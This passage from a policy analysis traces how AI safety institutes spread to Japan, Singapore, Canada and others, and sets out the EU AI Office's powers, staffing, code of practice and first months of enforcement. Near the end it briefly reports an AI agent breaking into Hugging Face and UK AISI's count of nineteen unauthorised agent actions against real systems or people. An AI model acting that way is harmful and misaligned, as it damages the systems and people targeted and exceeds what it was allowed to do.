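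A government imitating Britain and America would likely cite their institutes, adopt a similar design and move soon after them. Japan did all three. In December 2023 its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, told an expert council that international awareness of AI safety was growing and that Japan needed an organisation to study evaluation methods and create standards. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* reports that the planned body would coordinate with the British and American institutes.

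Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024, three and a half months after the Bletchley summit, inside an existing agency that promotes information technology. The economy ministry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024) described it as a response to "growing international interests" in AI safety. MLex's *Japan launches its own AI safety institute* (2024) reported that the institute would develop evaluation standards "in lock step" with its British and American counterparts.

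Kishida's plan may have been more ambitious than the British model. Digital Watch reported that the institute was also expected to accredit AI companies, which could have given it some influence over which companies did business. DataGuidance's *Japan* does not include accreditation in its list of the institute's tasks at launch, which were studying safety evaluation and standards, working out how to carry out assessments, and cooperating with institutes abroad.

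Japan also had its own reasons for acting. In 2023 it had led the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) says it was founded "following" both that process and the British summit. Japan might well have set up some body for AI safety without the summit, but it probably would not have set up such a similar one so soon.

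Imitation of Britain does not explain why Japan had no AI regulator to begin with. According to an expert on Japan consulted for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), Japanese ministries often rely on guidance that companies treat almost as an order. A government that can get companies to comply through guidance has less need for legal powers.

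### Singapore, Canada and the international network

Singapore joined in even more cheaply. In May 2024 it gave the role of AI safety institute to its Digital Trust Centre, a research body it had funded since 2022. Araujo and colleagues could not tell that autumn whether the centre's work had changed much to fit the role.

Canada, like Japan, seems to have taken the idea of an institute from abroad, but its reluctance to regulate had domestic causes. In April 2024 it announced C$50 million for an institute, which it has since renamed the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute and, in 2026, promised to expand. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government preferred to regulate by sector because it wanted to commercialise AI. Canada also has a voluntary code for AI developers, but it carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed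 it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to launch an international network of AI testing institutes to share methods and align their technical work. The network gave governments another reason to have an institute, since a country with few experts could gain a good deal by joining. It can't have been Japan's original motive, because Japan had set up its institute three months earlier.

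Members of the network did not have to give up legal powers, either. The EU's representative, the EU AI Office, is a regulator. Governments that wanted to take part needed a technical body, but they could have given it as much authority as they liked.

An institute was easier to set up without regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues suggest that avoiding these powers "minimized political complexities", which would have made the model attractive to a government in a hurry. However, they say explicitly that they are not trying to explain why the institutes arose.

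Personal contact also helped the model spread. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. Olivia Shen, who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues provide the broadest evidence of how far the model had spread by August 2026. They studied 20 "middle powers", which they define as places with influence over AI policy but no frontier developer of their own. These include the EU, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Britain, which counts because Google DeepMind's parent company is American.

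Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions on general-purpose AI. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, test models or check claims about them, detect banned uses, and report serious incidents. They read the original texts instead of news reports or summaries, and AI models helped extract much of the material. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. They asked outside experts to check their findings for each jurisdiction. The dataset contains 101 documents and 382 provisions.

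Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or an equivalent body for evaluating models. No named institute had enforcement powers, and of the 11 bodies, only the EU AI Office could act on its findings. Laws requiring model testing were also rare. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, only six were in binding law, and two of those set up arrangements for testing without requiring it.

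This is what one would expect if governments had copied Britain and America. But they could also have reached the same design separately, because most of them faced models built elsewhere by companies they could not easily control. Testing may have seemed more achievable than enforcement. The study examined legal texts, which are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves out national security rules, many of which are secret, and its jurisdictions are not a random sample, since the team chose them partly for regional spread and for the languages its members could read.

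A country can copy the institute and still regulate, as South Korea did. Its safety institute has no enforcement powers, but the country's AI Framework Act of 2025 places binding duties on developers of the most powerful models, such as assessing the models' risks. Those duties cover only models that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and also meet separate tests for how advanced they are and how much harm they could do.

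## The EU AI Office and why the EU created a regulator

The European Union was already negotiating an AI law when Britain and the United States announced their institutes. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 EU legislators were deciding what to add to a bill they already had, while British ministers still had to decide whether to start one on frontier models.

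The 2021 draft sorted AI by its uses, much as the British white paper later did. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It contained almost nothing about models that weren't built for a particular use.

ChatGPT exposed that gap while legislators could still change the text. They had already accepted binding rules, fines and enforcement authorities, so adding a chapter on general-purpose models was much easier than starting from nothing. But timing doesn't explain everything. In November 2023 three powerful governments tried to keep binding rules for these models out of the Act, and for a few weeks it looked as if they might succeed.

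### Why the EU was inclined to regulate

Much of the EU's work is writing common rules for a single market. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites Article 114 of the EU's treaty, which lets it harmonise national laws so that the market works as one. Without a European law, Germany might have required one test of a new model, Italy another and France none. A developer can follow one set of rules more cheaply than 27. Concern about burdens on business was therefore partly an argument for regulation in Brussels, although British ministers used it as an argument against.

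A British-style institute would also have suited the EU less well. Donelan had stressed tests that touched on national security, but EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Commission has no intelligence agency to share secrets about weapons. Member states could set up their own institutes. France created a centre for evaluating AI, although Araujo and colleagues thought the French approach gave more weight to innovation than the British one.

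The Commission also had a recent model for supervising large technology companies. The EU's privacy law had left enforcement to national authorities, some of which were understaffed and inconsistent. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, the Commission supervises the largest platforms itself. The platforms' main duties began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, treats this supervisory role as the closest precedent for the AI Office. The idea of a central regulator for a few very large companies, most of them American, was therefore familiar in Brussels by the last stage of the AI Act negotiations.

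### The dispute of November 2023

By late October 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states were converging on a tiered system, with stricter rules for the most powerful foundation models. Then France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, turned against it. The Parliament's officials walked out of one technical meeting in protest.

In a joint paper that month, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. A governance body might help write guidelines and check the cards. The governments wanted no penalties at first, though they might add some later if companies kept breaking the code.

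They defended this with two arguments that British ministers had also used. They wrote that the danger came from the uses of AI, not the technology itself, and that untested rules could hold back European companies. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both developers of language models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, campaigned against strict rules for such companies.

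The investment argument was in one respect more plausible in the EU than in Britain, because France and Germany each had a young company that was building general-purpose models to rival OpenAI's and needed capital. Britain had no independent company of this kind, since Google owned DeepMind. But the claim that danger depends on use left the same gap as it had in the British white paper.

The proposal would have given the EU an arrangement fairly close to Britain's, in which public experts could examine what companies disclosed but could not punish them. The Parliament rejected it, and because both sides had to approve the law, the three governments could not impose their version. Sunak's government had a majority in the House of Commons, so it faced no such opponent.

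### How the December compromise answered the objections

The deal of 8 December kept binding rules for all general-purpose models but limited the heaviest duties to a few. According to the European Commission, every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of models with "systemic risk", serious enough to affect the whole EU, must also notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

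Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which was already on sale, above the EU's threshold.

The Act includes ways to correct its fixed threshold, which can become outdated, as critics of thresholds point out. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk because of the model's capabilities. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Act also sets no pass marks for safety tests. In those respects it is closer to a disclosure law with extra duties than to a law that fixes in advance how safe a model must be.

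The compromise addressed the concern about investment mainly by sparing smaller companies. Mistral's 2023 models were far below the threshold, and developers who released models under free and open-source licences were exempt from some of the paperwork unless their models posed systemic risk. The maximum fines for model developers were lower than those for companies that used AI in banned ways. The three governments also got a version of what they had asked for, a code of practice that companies could use to show that they complied, but the duties themselves would be law.

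Emmanuel Macron, the French president, still objected, warning days after the deal that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. His complaint has some merit for a company like Mistral, which would have to take on the heavier duties if it caught up with the leaders. But OpenAI and Google would have the same duties for models they sold in Europe, so the threshold did not put Mistral at a disadvantage against them in its home market.

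### A regulator without powers for its first two years

It is easy to exaggerate how closely the EU regulator and the British and American institutes coincided. In November 2023 the EU had no AI Office, and it had not agreed on its law. The main dates are:

- 24 January 2024: the Commission decides to create the AI Office.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: duties begin for developers of general-purpose models.
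- 2 August 2026: the Commission can enforce those duties.
- 2 August 2027: developers must have brought models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

The Commission created the Office by a decision in January, before the Act was enacted, though Araujo and colleagues place its launch afterward. The definition of the Office in the online copy of *Article 92* at artificialintelligenceact.eu refers to that decision. The decision gave the Office staff and tasks, but its powers over developers came from the Act.

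The Office therefore could not compel a developer to do anything for almost two and a half years. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, before the EU could demand access to one. Donelan had warned that laws were too slow for AI, and the EU's timetable supports that warning. Enforcement began more than five years after the Commission proposed the Act, and 32 months after the December deal. Still, the Commission could talk to developers while it waited for its powers.

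### What the Office can demand

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office does most of the work of using them:

- Under Article 91, it can request the documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply (Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*).
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 92* adds that it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
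- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. It can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fines also apply to a company that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same 3% ceiling for all of these offences, though Christoph gives a lower maximum for such refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. For one with a turnover of €20 million, the ceiling would be €15 million, or three quarters of a year's revenue. A fine must be proportionate,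 so the Commission could hardly fine a small company that much for a minor lapse.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added more detailed rules in July 2026. It lets officials ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also require the company to switch off logs that might track their tests. In 2023, British officials had to negotiate over both access and logging, and they never got the weights.

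The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the model poses an urgent risk of serious damage. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law. Before imposing an ordinary fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

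The Office therefore has all four powers that separate a regulator from a testing institute. Developers do not need its permission to release a model, so it is not a licensing authority.

### One refusal, three authorities

Suppose an American company has trained a model that is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It plans to sell the model worldwide in three weeks and refuses to let any government examine it first.

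In November 2023 no government could have made the company hand over the model. UK AISI could have asked again, and ministers could have complained in public. US AISI had no money from Congress yet, and the EU AI Office did not exist. Biden's order would soon let the Department of Commerce demand the results of the company's own tests if the model was above the American threshold, but it gave officials no right to run tests themselves.

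By December 2026, Britain's position had changed least. UK AISI still needed consent to test models, and the clause that might give ministers a right to test them was not yet law.

CAISI, the renamed American institute, had no legal right to the model either, but the White House could put pressure on the developer. It had done so that autumn, when it asked to review new models before UK AISI did. Kelly reported that an unnamed official called this the government's policy for every new frontier model. A company that depends on the White House's goodwill might well agree, but because of political pressure rather than a legal duty. Ruberry also reported growing concern about how little the administration had disclosed of its AI security framework.

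The EU AI Office should already know about the model, because a developer has to notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one above the threshold. The Office could ask for documents and then for access. If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it, and in an urgent case could try to block the launch in Europe.

The developer's lawyers would have one good argument against handing the model over early, which is that it was still a prototype and the Office had no right to examine it until launch. The definition in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission could answer that a duty to give notice during development would make little sense if the Act did not cover models until their release, and that an order to keep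 a model off the market must come before launch to be of much use. A court might have to decide. The exclusion could matter even more for a model that the company uses internally and never sells.

The company could also sell the model everywhere except the EU, and hackers abroad would then still have it.

The closest real case also ended in negotiation. In September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with worrying hacking abilities that the company had released only to a limited group. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Brussels had been negotiating for access, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months.

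This is weak evidence against the Office's powers, since the Commission could not yet enforce them for much of that time, and the model's limited release may have left its legal status in doubt. But the cybersecurity agency got the access rather than the AI Office, which suggests that the EU obtained it by persuasion. Like Britain in the dispute over Mythos 5.1, the EU depended on Anthropic's willingness to cooperate, though only the EU had a legal power to fall back on.

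### A small staff and a code written with industry

The Office has a small staff for the size of its job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. UK AISI, which had no rules to enforce, had more than 100 technical specialists. Job titles make an exact comparison difficult, but the EU seems to have put considerably fewer people on testing than Britain did.

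Britain's high salaries and informal methods helped it recruit, and the EU can make up only part of the difference by hiring outside experts. It has to check whether an expert has had contracts with the model's developer in the past year, a sensible rule that excludes some of the people who know the models best. Christoph thinks qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer than the Office's own staff. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

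With so few experts, the Office relied heavily on a code of practice to turn broad duties into specific steps. Independent academics and other specialists led the drafting, hundreds of organisations commented, and developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

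Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. X accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Signing is voluntary, but according to Christoph, the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send more requests for information to non-signatories.

Critics can fairly object that companies helped write the standard by which the Office will judge them. The companies also had much of the knowledge needed to write it, and UK AISI was careful not to offend them because it depended on them in the same way. The EU's advantage is that a company cannot escape the duties by rejecting the code. Meta still has to assess the risks of any model above the threshold, and the Commission can fine it if it does not.

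The code may also protect people outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that its safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a different model for each market would be expensive. They contrast this with paperwork about the model, which a company can easily prepare for European customers only. If the argument is right, a British hospital could benefit from tests that British law does not require.

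### Postponing the rules for high-risk uses

The EU had more trouble with the older part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The European Parliament and Council adopted the change in July 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Some of the rules will now begin in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

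The European Parliament and Council explained in the amending law that the technical standards companies needed and the national bodies that would supervise them were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about the national contact point they were supposed to set up by August 2025.

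British ministers warned in 2023 that detailed AI laws would be rigid and hard to apply, and they were largely right about the rules for high-risk uses, which the Omnibus postponed. But it did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules covered a limited number of developers and needed only one central office, so they did not have to wait for 27 governments to appoint supervisors. The postponed rules resemble the economy-wide regulation that Britain rejected in its white paper, while the general-purpose rules are much closer to the narrow frontier law that Britain could have passed but didn't.

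Even so, the Omnibus may have made the Office's job harder. Christoph notes that the proposal also put the Office in charge of certain AI systems whose makers built the underlying model, and of AI within very large online platforms.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Office used its new powers quickly but cautiously. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, it sent model developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

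The AI Office does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a model off the market by early December. Four months is a short time, and the Commission imposed no fines in the first year of the Digital Services Act either, although it had opened several cases by then. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Because only about 35 people worked on enforcement, she wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

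The Office had already missed one chance to show that it was well informed. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who had led work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to Gao. By then, developers had been required to report serious incidents for almost a year. That duty may not have covered the break-in, partly because of the exclusion for models still in development. If it did not, the Act's reporting rules left out the kind of incident that had worried its drafters.

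Enforcement also carries a political risk that UK AISI does not face in the same form. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks the Act has faltered and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Even with all the legal powers it needs, the Commission might hesitate to recall an American company's leading model.

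### Learning while regulating

Sunak had argued that governments should understand frontier AI before they wrote laws for it, but the EU passed its law first and used it to learn about the technology. From August 2025 developers had to notify the Commission of their most advanced models, and the Office discussed with them how they assessed and reduced risks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, calls these discussions "technical compliance dialogues" and says they are the Office's preferred first tool, even now that it can impose fines.

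The dialogues are evidence against the fear that companies will stop talking to anyone who might punish them. Developers knew that the Office would get the power to fine them in a year, and most of the developers concerned still signed the code and took part in the dialogues. But they did so before the Office could fine them. Mätzler, who represents model developers before the Office, calls its approach during that year "very cooperative". Nobody yet knows whether engineers will be as open with officials who have just fined their company.

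The EU has also changed its rules in response to experience. Legislators agreed the Digital Omnibus in about eight months, less than the year that Donelan gave as the average for a British law. That speed should somewhat reassure governments that worry about locking themselves into a bad AI law. However, companies that had prepared for the original deadline may be unhappy with the result, and Leicht counts the repeated delays as a failure.

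The Office has done less to investigate what developers themselves don't know, which requires experiments. UK AISI has publicly reported far more of these. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 UK AISI reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A regulator can use findings like these, and the Office belongs to the same international network as UK AISI. The Office has 38 people working on AI safety, so it will probably have to rely on other people's experiments for some time.
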